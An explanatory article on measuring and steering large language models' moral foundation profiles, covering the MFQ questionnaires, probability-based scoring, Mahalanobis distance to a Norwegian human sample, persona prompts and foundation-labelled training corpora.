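# Steering Language Models Toward Target Moral Foundation Profiles

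## What is a moral foundation profile, and how is it read from a language model?

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, describes a person's moral outlook as a set of weights on a few separate concerns. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, drawing on evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, to explain how moral codes around the world can share so much and still conflict so sharply. The standard version has five concerns, or moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory holds that all people can respond to all five, but that individuals and cultures weight them differently. A moral foundation profile is one respondent's set of scores on the five foundations.

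Psychologists built questionnaires to measure these profiles in people. Computer scientists now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Some of them also try to steer a model toward a target profile, so that it gives more weight to loyalty, for example, or answers the way an average Norwegian would. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, are motivated by the number of people and firms now using these models. They ask whether the models' moral outlook resembles that of human beings and how to change it if it doesn't. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, use steering to test whether a model that gives human-like moral answers has an organised set of moral concepts inside it or only imitates moral talk.

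### Five foundations in two clusters

In the theory, each foundation corresponds to a problem that human ancestors faced in living together. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the theorists' list: care goes back to protecting children, fairness to benefiting from two-way partnerships, loyalty to forming coalitions that hold together, authority to getting along inside a hierarchy, and purity to avoiding infectious disease. A much wider range of situations can now trigger these foundations. For example, a cartoon character with big eyes can trigger care, and a vending machine that takes a coin and dispenses nothing can trigger fairness.

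| Foundation | Cluster | Typical emotions | A questionnaire item, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Does it bear on right and wrong that someone looked after a weak person? |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Does it bear on right and wrong that some people got worse treatment than others? |
| Loyalty | Binding | Group pride, rage at traitors | You should stand by your family even after a relative has done wrong. |
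| Authority | Binding | Respect, fear | Children all have to learn to respect authority. |
| Purity | Binding | Disgust | Disgusting acts are wrong even if they hurt nobody. |

The table groups the five foundations into two clusters. The theory calls care and fairness individualizing because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and it calls loyalty, authority and purity binding because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations and lower on the binding ones. The theory describes what people moralise about and takes no position on what they should moralise about. Psychologists still dispute whether its five-part structure holds across cultures.

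### The questionnaires and the vignettes

The standard instrument is the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30). *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) explains that earlier measures of moral competence covered empathy and justice but left out the rest of what people treat as moral. In the first half of the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they judge something right or wrong, and in the second half they agree or disagree with moral statements. Each half has three items per foundation.

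A foundation score is the sum of the six answers. The self-scoring *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) numbers the answer options from 0 to 5, so scores run from 0 to 30. The Norwegian version numbers the same six options from 1 to 6, so scores run from 6 to 36. Adding six points to an American score makes it comparable to a Norwegian one.

Both versions also include two attention checks that don't count toward any foundation. These items have obvious answers, so they reveal which respondents are ignoring the content. One is about whether a person's skill at math is relevant to right and wrong.

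The questionnaire has known weaknesses. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues reviewed a decade of its use and found that the six items for a foundation often correlate with one another less than convention requires, especially outside Western samples. They also found that people in different countries use the items differently enough to make comparisons of raw scores between countries doubtful. They argued that "fairness" had combined two beliefs, equality (people should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they have earned). A person can hold both or neither, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

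Their replacement is the MFQ-2. The team wrote 116 draft items and cut them to 36 over successive rounds of testing, first in samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then in 19 populations. Six items each measure care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One equality item is that the world would be better if everybody earned the same, and one proportionality item is that harder workers should end up richer. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and each foundation's score is the average of its six answers instead of their sum. The team dropped the relevance ratings because they had lowered the consistency of the scales and confused some researchers.

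Point shifts in steering studies can't be compared directly across the two scales, because one point is a quarter of the range on the MFQ-2 but a thirtieth on the Norwegian MFQ-30. Yu and colleagues use the MFQ-2 but average equality and proportionality back into a single fairness score, so their profiles still have five numbers.

The third instrument is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. It contains about 130 short scenes, each showing either a violation of one foundation or a breach of social convention that isn't immoral. An invented example of a care violation would be a man laughing at a stranger who has fallen on the ice. People can rate how wrong each scene is, but steering researchers mostly run the scenes for one foundation, such as care, and some contrasting scenes through a model and look for the difference in its internal state.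 That takes more text than the original set provides, so Yu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 mini, write more scenes in the same style and had human experts check them. This brought the total to 1,325, a little over 200 per category. The scenes average about 12 to 15 words in every category, and no single difference in emotional tone separates the moral scenes from the merely unconventional ones. If the care scenes had been longer or gloomier than the others, a supposed care direction inside the model might have represented length or gloom instead.

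### The human reference: 1,282 Norwegians

A model's scores are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. The most fully described human reference in this literature is a Norwegian sample, collected through a web panel in September 2021, with highly educated adults slightly over-represented. Enstad and Finseraas (2024) collected it to study politics. Their paper, *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters*, found that left-wing voters weighted care and fairness well above the binding foundations, while right-wing voters weighted the two groups more equally. Andersen and Dichas reused the data from the 1,282 respondents who remained after screening for inattention. Their summary of the sample is below. The last five rows give the correlations between foundation scores.

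| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Consistency (α) | .62 | .64 | .71 | .68 | .72 |
| Correlation with care | | .61 | .37 | .18 | .32 |
| Correlation with fairness | .61 | | .30 | .08 | .22 |
| Correlation with loyalty | .37 | .30 | | .67 | .64 |
| Correlation with authority | .18 | .08 | .67 | | .65 |
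| Correlation with purity | .32 | .22 | .64 | .65 | |

Scores for care and fairness are roughly five to seven points higher than those for the binding foundations. The correlations also show two clusters. Norwegians who score high on care tend to score high on fairness (.61), and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations across the clusters are weaker, from .08 to .37, and how much someone cares about fairness barely predicts how much they respect authority.

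The Norwegian means are similar to American ones. Graham, Haidt and Nosek give averages for politically moderate Americans that, with six points added, are 26.2, 26.5, 22.0, 22.5 and 18.6 in the order of the table. None differs from the Norwegian mean by more than 1.4 points. Given what Atari and colleagues say about comparing countries, this similarity is at best a reassuring coincidence, but it does suggest that the Norwegian figures are not unusual.

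The consistency row reports Cronbach's α, which measures how closely the six items of a foundation agree with one another. Care, fairness and authority all fall below the usual minimum of .70, though authority only just does. Some of the spread in the human scores is therefore noise in the instrument, and this noise affects any measure of closeness to the sample.

### From answer digits to a score

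Andersen and Dichas read a model's survey answers from the probabilities it computes before it writes anything. They first tried having models write down a number, but one Norwegian model wrote prose instead, and another mostly repeated a single digit.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits convert into probabilities. The researchers show the model one questionnaire item with its six answer options, append the Norwegian word for "Answer:", and stop at the point where the next token would be the reply. They keep the logits of the digits 1 to 6, discard everything else, and rescale so that the six probabilities add up to one. (The rescaling function is the softmax.) The item score is the average of the digits, each weighted by its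 probability $p_k$:

$$\text{item score} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k \cdot p_k$$

Suppose that the digits hold 80 per cent of the model's probability on some care item, and that after rescaling the split is .02, .03, .05, .20, .40 and .30 for the digits 1 to 6. The item score is then

$$1(.02) + 2(.03) + 3(.05) + 4(.20) + 5(.40) + 6(.30) = 4.83.$$

If the other five care items score 5.10, 4.60, 5.50, 4.90 and 5.20, the care score is their sum plus 4.83, or 30.13. Repeating this for the remaining foundations gives a profile of five numbers on the same scale as a human respondent's. Yu and colleagues do the same with the digits 1 to 5 of the MFQ-2, but average the item scores instead of summing them.

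Reading a score this way involves no sampling, so the same prompt always yields the same number. It also shows a shift of a tenth of a point when a written digit would stay at 5. Both properties make it well suited to measuring small effects of steering.

It also discards information. After rescaling, the score no longer shows how likely the model was to answer with a digit at all, so a model that would have written prose 99 times out of 100 still gets a score from the remaining hundredth. Averaging also loses the spread of the probabilities. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 6 scores 3.5, and so does one that divides it evenly among all six digits.

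The procedure also can't show whether a model's care answers rise and fall with its fairness answers, as they do among people. Each item goes to the model in a fresh conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. The researchers therefore get one profile per model and no equivalent of the correlations in the table above. They can still check whether a model's averages match the Norwegian averages.

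### Three kinds of target, and a distance for one of them

Steering experiments have used three kinds of goal. The narrowest is to raise the score of one foundation, such as loyalty, without changing the other four, a property called selectivity. A broader goal is to raise a whole cluster, for instance to make a model answer like someone who puts family, institutions and tradition before individual wishes. Researchers judge this by the contrast between the two clusters, so loyalty, authority and purity can move together. The third is to match the average profile of a human population, such as the 1,282 Norwegians, which may mean lowering some scores as well as raising others.

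For a population target, success means getting closer, so there has to be a measure of distance. The plain choice would be to take the gap on each foundation, square it and add up the squares. Andersen and Dichas use the squared Mahalanobis distance instead, which takes into account how people actually vary:

$$d^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

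Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's five scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the five human means, and $\Sigma$ is the human covariance matrix, which records how much people's scores on each foundation vary and which foundations vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives a gap between the model's scores and the human means more weight the less people vary in the direction of that gap.

Two foundations are enough to see the effect. Measure each gap in human standard deviations, call the gaps $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the foundations. The formula becomes

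$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2r\,z_1 z_2}{1 - r^2}.$$

For care and fairness in Norway, $r$ is .61. If a model scores one standard deviation above the mean on both, at 30.9 for care and 30.8 for fairness, the numerator is 1 + 1 − 1.22 = 0.78, the denominator is 0.628, and $d^2$ is about 1.24. If it scores the same on care but one standard deviation below the mean on fairness, at 23.2, the last term changes sign, the numerator rises to 3.22, and $d^2$ is about 5.13. Each score is as far from its mean as before, but $d^2$ is roughly four times as large because far more Norwegians are high on both foundations than are high on one and low on the other.

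The same arithmetic on all five foundations shows that the targets conflict. Using the published correlations, raising loyalty alone by one standard deviation from the Norwegian average gives a $d^2$ of about 2.3. Raising loyalty, authority and purity together by one standard deviation each gives only about 1.5. A perfectly selective push on a single foundation therefore produces a profile that is unusual among people, and the profile gets more unusual the better the push works.

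A $d^2$ value can be judged against the mean $d^2$ of everyone in the population, which always equals the number of dimensions, here five. A typical Norwegian therefore has a $d^2$ of about 5 from the Norwegian average. A value near zero means that a profile is close to average on all five foundations, which is true of very few people.

A respondent can get a low distance without paying attention to the questions. If it always spreads its probability evenly over the six digits, it scores 3.5 on each item and 21 on each foundation. Its $d^2$, calculated from the published figures, is about 3.8, which would place it closer to the Norwegian average than the typical Norwegian is. This is why Andersen and Dichas compute distances only for models that pass the attention check, which three of their six did.

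### Two models before steering

Two of those three, Gemma 4 from Google and Qwen3-14B from Alibaba, passed regardless of how the answer scale was laid out, and they provide the baselines. Both are small enough that the researchers ran them on a single Apple computer. The researchers gave each model every item twice, once with 1 as the lowest answer and once with 1 as the highest. They then converted the second set of answers to the first scale by subtracting each from seven, and averaged the two profiles.

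Gemma 4 exaggerates the human pattern. It scores 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, against human means of 26.7 and 27.0, while its loyalty, authority and purity scores are close to the Norwegian means. The clusters are in the same order as in the human data, but the gap between them is about 11 points, compared with fewer than six for the Norwegians. The model's $d^2$ is 3.65. Both raised scores are in the same cluster, so they add less to $d^2$ than their size suggests, as in the worked example. Both are also close to the maximum of 36. The care score corresponds to an average answer of 5.5 out of 6, so an experiment could raise it by at most three points and would have to lower it to bring the model closer to the Norwegian profile.

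Qwen3-14B departs from the human pattern in a different way. Its care and fairness scores are less elevated, but its purity score is 26.7, compared with a Norwegian mean of 20.0, the lowest of the five foundations. Among people, purity correlates with loyalty and authority. In this model, purity is elevated without them, to about the Norwegian mean for care. A purity score this high would give a squared Mahalanobis distance ($d^2$) of about 3.7 even if the other four scores were exactly at their human means. The model's full $d^2$ is 6.26. Andersen and Dichas also found elevated purity in the smaller Qwen3-8B, and they interpret it as an ordered profile that differs from the human one rather than a failure to answer coherently. That seems right, though two models from one family provide little independent evidence.

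These baselines depend heavily on how the answers are numbered. With 1 as the lowest answer, Gemma 4's $d^2$ is 5.42 and Qwen3-14B's is 8.98. Reversing the scale, with the same questions, cuts these distances by about half, to 2.80 and 4.42. The researchers say they can't tell which run is nearer the truth. They offer the midpoint as a score that doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, but don't claim that it is more accurate. A steering effect therefore has to be judged against a baseline that moves by several units of $d^2$ when the scale is reversed.

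Researchers have tried to change such profiles in three ways. Persona conditioning describes a person or an outlook in the prompt so that the model answers as that person would. Fine-tuning permanently changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller body of text, here text labelled with moral foundations. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

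## How far does a persona prompt move the profile?

Persona conditioning takes the least work of the three methods, because the researcher changes only the prompt. In a chat model, the description of the person usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models available only through a paid interface.

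### Why a few sentences can move thirty answers

A language model computes next-token probabilities from all the text in its context. If the persona is placed before each of the thirty items, it affects each answer separately. The answers can therefore be consistent with one another even though the model has no record of its earlier ones.

Some answers shift because the persona and the item have nearly the same content. If the persona describes someone who respects authority, a model needs little more than reading comprehension to agree that children should learn to respect authority. Answers also shift on items that share no words with the persona, probably because the opinions of the people who wrote the training text tend to be correlated. Someone who defends traditional sex roles in one paragraph is more likely than average to defend chastity in the next. Learning these correlations helps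 a model predict the text, so a persona changes the probabilities of its answers even on subjects the persona doesn't mention. Only this second kind of shift shows that a model has learned how moral concerns go together in people.

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was the first work to look for such bundles with tools from Moral Foundations Theory. It gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families a liberal or conservative American political identity and examined the moral content of the text they generated. The text leaned toward the moral concerns associated with the group in the prompt, a capability Simmons called moral mimicry. The term describes the direction of the lean but not its size, so text that exaggerates a conservative's moral concerns would also count as mimicry.

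### Political personas on GPT-3

Measuring how far a persona prompt moves the profile requires a questionnaire and human scores for comparison. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues had both in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), which they later published at a language-processing conference in November 2024. They gave the MFQ-30 to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, and ran their steering experiments on one version, DaVinci2, because its unprompted profile was the most human-like of the GPT-3 family. These models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as history.

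They asked DaVinci2 each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They averaged the six answers for a foundation, so scores ran from 0 to 5. Then they searched for the sentence that would raise each foundation most relative to the other four. Their appendix lists 25 candidates, four to six per foundation, most of them plain statements such as "You are a loyal person." The winners were these:

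| Foundation | Winning sentence |
|---|---|
| Care | "You do not like to cause harm." |
| Fairness | "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." |
| Loyalty | "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." |
| Authority | "You believe in traditional roles." |
| Purity | "You believe that some people are more important than others." |

The first four make sense, and two of them are close to the questionnaire's wording. One authority item is about men and women having different roles in society, and two loyalty items are about love of country and pride in its history.

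Oddly, the researchers had written the winning purity sentence as a candidate for authority. It beat "You believe in purity," "You believe in sanctity" and "You are religious," which they had written for purity. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that authority and purity may be correlated in GPT-3's answers, as they are among people. That could explain why an authority sentence raised purity, but not why it did so better than a sentence about purity. The selection rule may be part of the reason, because it favored a high purity score relative to the other foundations. A sentence could therefore also rank higher by lowering the other scores, and a belief that some people matter more than others might well lower fairness. A search that selects on the score alone can find a sentence that has little to do with the foundation it raises. The search also found no sentence that raised fairness without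 raising care.

The political personas were even simpler, for example "You are politically conservative." The team compared the resulting profiles with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: 1,613 anonymous internet participants, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Korean students. Their distance measure adds up the absolute differences between the model's score and the group's average on each of the five foundations, without accounting for correlations between foundations. The table shows each human group's distance from the unprompted model and from the model with the matching persona.

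| Human group | Sample | No persona | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Anonymous | 4.03 | 2.53 |
| | American | 4.83 | 2.60 |
| | Korean | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Moderates | Anonymous | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| | American | 2.98 | 1.88 |
| | Korean | 2.88 | 1.58 |
| Conservatives | Anonymous | 1.23 | 2.44 |
| | American | 2.57 | 2.90 |
| | Korean | 2.57 | 2.97 |

The liberal persona brought the model much closer to liberals in all three samples. The conservative persona moved it further from conservatives in all three, and nearly doubled the distance in the anonymous sample. The moderate persona came closer to conservatives than the conservative persona did, with distances of 1.77, 2.23 and 1.03. Even the liberal persona came closer to Korean conservatives (2.67) than the conservative one did.

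The main reason was fairness. Real conservatives give it a lot of weight, but under the conservative persona DaVinci2 marked it down. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed "a sort of caricature of political conservatism" from its training data. (They also ran the personas through a simulated request for a charity donation, where the conservative one usually refused to give.)

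Caricature is a reasonable reading, but the comparison makes the unprompted model look better than it was. Without a persona, DaVinci2 weighted the five foundations fairly evenly, which is roughly how American conservatives weight them. The model started close to conservatives without having represented them, so almost any large shift would have moved it further away. The increases for Americans and Koreans are also small, at 0.3 and 0.4 spread over five foundations. These results come from only one model, and the team found that the other GPT-3 versions and PaLM adapted less well to political personas than DaVinci2 did.

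Münker (2024), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with open models of 7 to 176 billion parameters and the same three human samples. The prompts asked for the views of someone "politically and ethically" conservative, moderate or liberal. The personas again matched human conservatives less closely than human liberals, with average squared errors of 0.972 and 0.665. Model size made no consistent difference. The poorer match for conservatives is therefore not limited to DaVinci2, but the error alone can't show whether the models exaggerated conservatism or stayed too liberal. Münker leans toward the second explanation and describes a left-leaning bias.

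### Two opposed personas in Norwegian

When a prompt gives only a political label, the model has to infer which foundations go with which party. In the Norwegian study, Andersen and Dichas began with personas that describe the theory's two clusters directly. The individualizing persona cares deeply that nobody should suffer needlessly, wants to protect the vulnerable and see everyone treated fairly, and always puts the individual ahead of rules and group interests. The binding persona believes that society works best through shared values and order, and prizes loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions and traditions, and the preservation of what earlier generations built.

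To measure the effect, Andersen and Dichas compare the two personas with each other and leave the unprompted model out of it. Let $B$ be the average of a model's loyalty, authority and purity scores and $I$ the average of its care and fairness scores. The subscripts give the persona:

$$\text{contrast} = (B_{\text{bind}} - B_{\text{ind}}) + (I_{\text{ind}} - I_{\text{bind}})$$

Suppose a model averages 31 on the binding foundations under the binding persona and 17 under the individualizing persona, while its average on care and fairness is 24 under the binding persona and 34 under the individualizing one. The contrast is (31 − 17) + (34 − 24) = 24. Each average lies between 6 and 36, so each difference is at most 30 and the contrast is at most 60. A model would reach 60 only by giving the most extreme answer to all thirty items and reversing every answer when the persona changed.

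| Model | Contrast | Share of maximum | Attention check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 32.6 | 54% | Passed |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 37% | Passed |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 33% | Passed |
| NorMistral-11B-Thinking | about 11.5 | 19% | Failed |
| NorMistral-7B | 1.8 | 3% | Failed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4 | 1% | Failed |

These are big shifts by human standards. The contrast measures how far the gap between the two clusters moves. Among Norwegians, the standard deviation of that gap, calculated from published figures, is about 4.5 points. If the gap is roughly normally distributed, 95 per cent of Norwegians fall within a range of about 18 points. All three models that engaged with the questionnaire had contrasts larger than that, so switching between two three-sentence descriptions changed each model's gap by more than the difference between nearly any two Norwegians in the sample.

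That is partly because the descriptions are extreme. Few people *always* put the individual ahead of rules. The descriptions also overlap heavily with the questionnaire, which has items about caring for the weak, fair treatment, loyalty to family and conforming to tradition. Andersen and Dichas rightly call these personas a sanity check. If a model's profile didn't move at all, the prompt would be having no effect, and a large move shows at least that it has one. Purity would have been a better test, because the binding persona contains nothing about disgust, chastity or the body, so a rise there would have had to come from learned association. But the contrast averages purity with loyalty and authority, so it doesn't separate learned association from overlap with the questionnaire.

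The researchers conclude that prompts have no effect on models that fail the attention check. This holds for NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose answers were nearly flat under either persona. NorMistral-11B-Thinking is an exception. It answered the attention items too poorly for its profile to count, but its contrast of 11.5 is well above zero.

### What the Nordic persona gave away

For the more ambitious goal of matching a population, Andersen and Dichas wrote a persona of a Norwegian drawn at random for a survey on moral intuitions. The person is over 18, probably a little better educated than average, and a member of a representative web panel. The person grew up in a Nordic welfare society, has "a moderate moral outlook" typical of Norwegians (the original is in Norwegian), and answers honestly and attentively.

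The persona brought all three engaged models closer to the Norwegian mean:

| Model | $d^2$ without persona | $d^2$ with persona | Reduction | Scale direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | Midpoint of both |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | Midpoint of both |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | Forward only |

The most striking figure, 77 per cent, is also the least reliable. It comes only from runs with 1 as the lowest answer, because Qwen3-8B failed the attention check on the reversed scale without the persona. It passed with the persona, so it has a midpoint of 1.81 but no baseline midpoint for comparison. For the other two models, the improvement is smaller than the effect of reversing the answer scale. Reversal alone moved Gemma 4's baseline by 2.6 units of $d^2$, while the persona moved its midpoint by 1.6. For Qwen3-14B, the figures are 4.6 and 3.9. Averaging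 the two directions removes much of this bias, but only if it is about equally strong in both, as the researchers acknowledge.

The percentages also refer to squared distance. In terms of distance itself, the reductions of 44, 62 and 77 per cent become 25, 38 and 52 per cent. The improvement is still substantial, and the order of the models doesn't change.

Andersen and Dichas put most weight on having written the persona without any distributional information from the human sample. They say it contains no foundation scores, answer frequencies or example responses. They also wrote a version that described Norwegians as weighting care and fairness somewhat above the other foundations, but rightly excluded it from their claims because it includes the answer. On their account, a short demographic description was enough for the models to produce the Norwegian profile without being given it.

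The word "moderate" is a problem for this account because, although it contains no number, it implies that answers should lie away from the ends of the scale. That hint is very useful for the Norwegian target, because the human means for the three binding foundations are all within a point of the scale's midpoint of 21. The means for care and fairness are about six points higher, but Gemma 4 overshot those badly, at 33.0 and 33.3.

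Suppose "moderate" only pulled every answer partway toward the middle. Pulling Gemma 4's scores halfway would put care at 27.0 and fairness at 27.2, against human means of 26.7 and 27.0, and would barely change the other three. If those three started at the human means, which is close to the truth, $d^2$ would be below 0.1, and the model would match the Norwegian profile almost perfectly without any information about Norwegians.

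The actual improvement, from 3.65 to 2.05, requires far less. Gemma 4's care and fairness scores need to fall by only about 1.6 points each, or roughly a quarter of a point per item. Choosing the top of the scale slightly less often would be enough. The same shift toward the midpoint would help Qwen3-14B, whose most unusual feature was its purity score of 26.7, because the midpoint lies between that score and the Norwegian mean of 20.0.

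The models may have toned down their answers, drawn on real knowledge about Norway, or done both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because every persona that used the word "moderate" also described a typical Norwegian. Three more personas would have helped: a moderate person of no nationality, a moderate person from a country with a very different profile, and a Norwegian whose outlook the text doesn't describe. Andersen and Dichas wrote a persona close to the third, mentioning neither the welfare society nor the moderate outlook, but they report no results for it. If that version had done as well as the full one, the objection would be much weaker.

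The word "moderate" also apparently doesn't have the same meaning for every model, so its effect on Gemma 4 can't be used to predict its effect on other models. In Münker's study of political personas, answers varied more across repeats under the moderate persona than under the liberal or conservative one, with an average variance of 0.372, compared with 0.150 when no persona was used. One model, Qwen 72B, accounts for much of the excess, and two others varied less under the moderate persona than with no persona.

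Matching a country's average also doesn't reproduce the variation among its people. If Norwegian scores are roughly normal, only 16 to 20 per cent of Norwegians are as close to the Norwegian mean as Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B are under the persona. A thousand runs of the same prompt would all produce the same typical Norwegian. That may be fine for a chatbot meant to reflect a country's average, but it would be useless as a substitute for a survey, where much of the interest is in how people differ.

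### Do personas reproduce groups or exaggerate them?

The political results suggest exaggeration, at least for GPT-3's conservatives. With national personas, the worry is instead that the model gives much the same answers whichever country the prompt names. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using personas from 19 countries. Each persona was only a keyword for the country, to avoid giving the model any ideas about it. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times per country. Münker concludes that the models homogenise moral diversity and represent Western countries better than others.

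For each of six models and 36 items, Münker tested whether answers differed more between country personas than across repeats of the same persona. The paper reports a "predominance" of null results, but 143 of the 216 tests were significant. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 items, while Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34. These tests don't show whether the differences were accurate, because a model that gave each country its own wrong profile would still pass all of them.

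The paper measures accuracy by comparing the models' answers with human answers from each country. Several of the mean differences it reports are above 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5, so the figures must be on some other scale and at best their order is informative. Even the order doesn't support the claim of a general Western advantage. The best-represented country is South Africa, and the five African countries have smaller errors on average (1.42) than the five European ones (1.57). Japan is the worst match overall, but the best of all 19 countries for Mistral 7B.

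*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared model estimates with survey data from 48 countries on the six foundations of the MFQ-2. The study asked models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, whereas a persona prompt tells the model to be that person. It therefore tested what a model can report about a country. A model playing a role might draw on the same information, but it may not do so equally well.

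*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human data came from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex distribution. Versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered every question ten times per country, for 103,680 answers in all, and the researchers ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini. The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and underestimate equality and purity nearly everywhere.

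To test whether English prompts were bringing out English-language stereotypes, the team collected new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, using translated surveys, and prompted the models in the same languages. The underestimates for non-Western populations remained. They also appeared with data from 63 countries on a questionnaire from a rival theory, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the MFQ-2. The human samples came from the internet and may be better educated and more globally connected than their countries as a whole, but such people would presumably be easier for a model to estimate.

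So personas don't reliably reproduce groups' views, and they err in more than one direction. A plausible explanation is the amount and kind of training text about each group. American political writing is full of descriptions of conservatives by their opponents and of conservatives at their most combative, which would teach a model an exaggerated version of the group. There is much less text about Moroccans' views on chastity or equal incomes, so a model may fall back on its usual answers. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for instance by comparing models trained on different mixtures of text.

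If it is right, Norway was a favourable place to try population steering. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the 48-country study, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Norway resembles both. A short persona for a typical Moroccan or Nigerian would be a much harder test, because the models' estimates for those countries were already too low, and telling the models to be moderate would probably not raise them.

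## What does fine-tuning on foundation-labelled data change?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If it works, the model's default answers change, so the prompt no longer has to describe a loyal or obedient person. A persona, by contrast, works only while it is in the prompt.

The obvious source of examples is text that people have already labelled with moral foundations. Several large collections exist, but their makers wanted programs that detect moral language or explain why a chatbot's reply seems wrong. They weren't trying to give a model a profile, which limits what a model can learn from the labels.

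### Who labelled the text

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 American presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California annotated the tweets, with at least three reading each one. They labelled the virtue and vice of each foundation separately (care and harm, for instance), or marked the tweet as non-moral.

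Ten of the 13 called themselves liberal to some degree. They also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and their averages can be converted to the Norwegian scale:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter annotators | 28.0 | 27.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Norwegian sample | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The annotators who labelled tweets for loyalty, authority or purity gave those concerns four to five points less weight than the average Norwegian. They may have missed appeals that a religious reader would notice at once, though they could still recognise an appeal to purity without sharing it. A model trained on their labels would learn to miss any appeals they missed.

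The annotators often disagreed. Hoover and colleagues encouraged them to trust their own judgement over conformity, and report that agreement beyond chance was low for every label. Agreement looks reasonably high after a correction for how rare the labels are, but much of it is on the many tweets where a foundation is absent. Someone collecting examples of purity needs agreement on the few tweets where it's present. The corpus also counts ties as positive, so a tweet is labelled purity if two of its four annotators chose that label.

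In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) reanalysed the corpus and found that annotators agreed less on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. (They count 23 annotators, while the original paper gives 13.) To test whether the disagreement was random, they trained one classifier to predict each label from the tweet alone, and another that also had a small set of adjustable weights for each annotator. The scores below are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed labels and false ones.

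| Foundation | Tweet only | Tweet and annotator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

Knowing who did the labelling helps most for purity and authority. Annotators disagree systematically on these two foundations, though the experiment can't show whether this comes from their moral outlook or from habits such as using a label generously. Either way, a majority vote on purity depends a good deal on who votes. A later corpus of 16,123 Reddit comments also relies on trained annotators, at least three per comment, and has a separate label for proportionality.

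Two other collections consist of moral rules that crowd workers wrote themselves. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), workers read everyday situations and wrote rules of thumb for them, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." The 104,000 situations came from Reddit, an advice column and a set of short stories. The resulting 292,000 rules have labels for the foundations involved, whether the act is legal and how many people are likely to agree. The team limits its claims to English-speaking North America. Fifty people labelled each rule in a subset of 400, but *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) points out that the public release contains no demographic information about the annotators.

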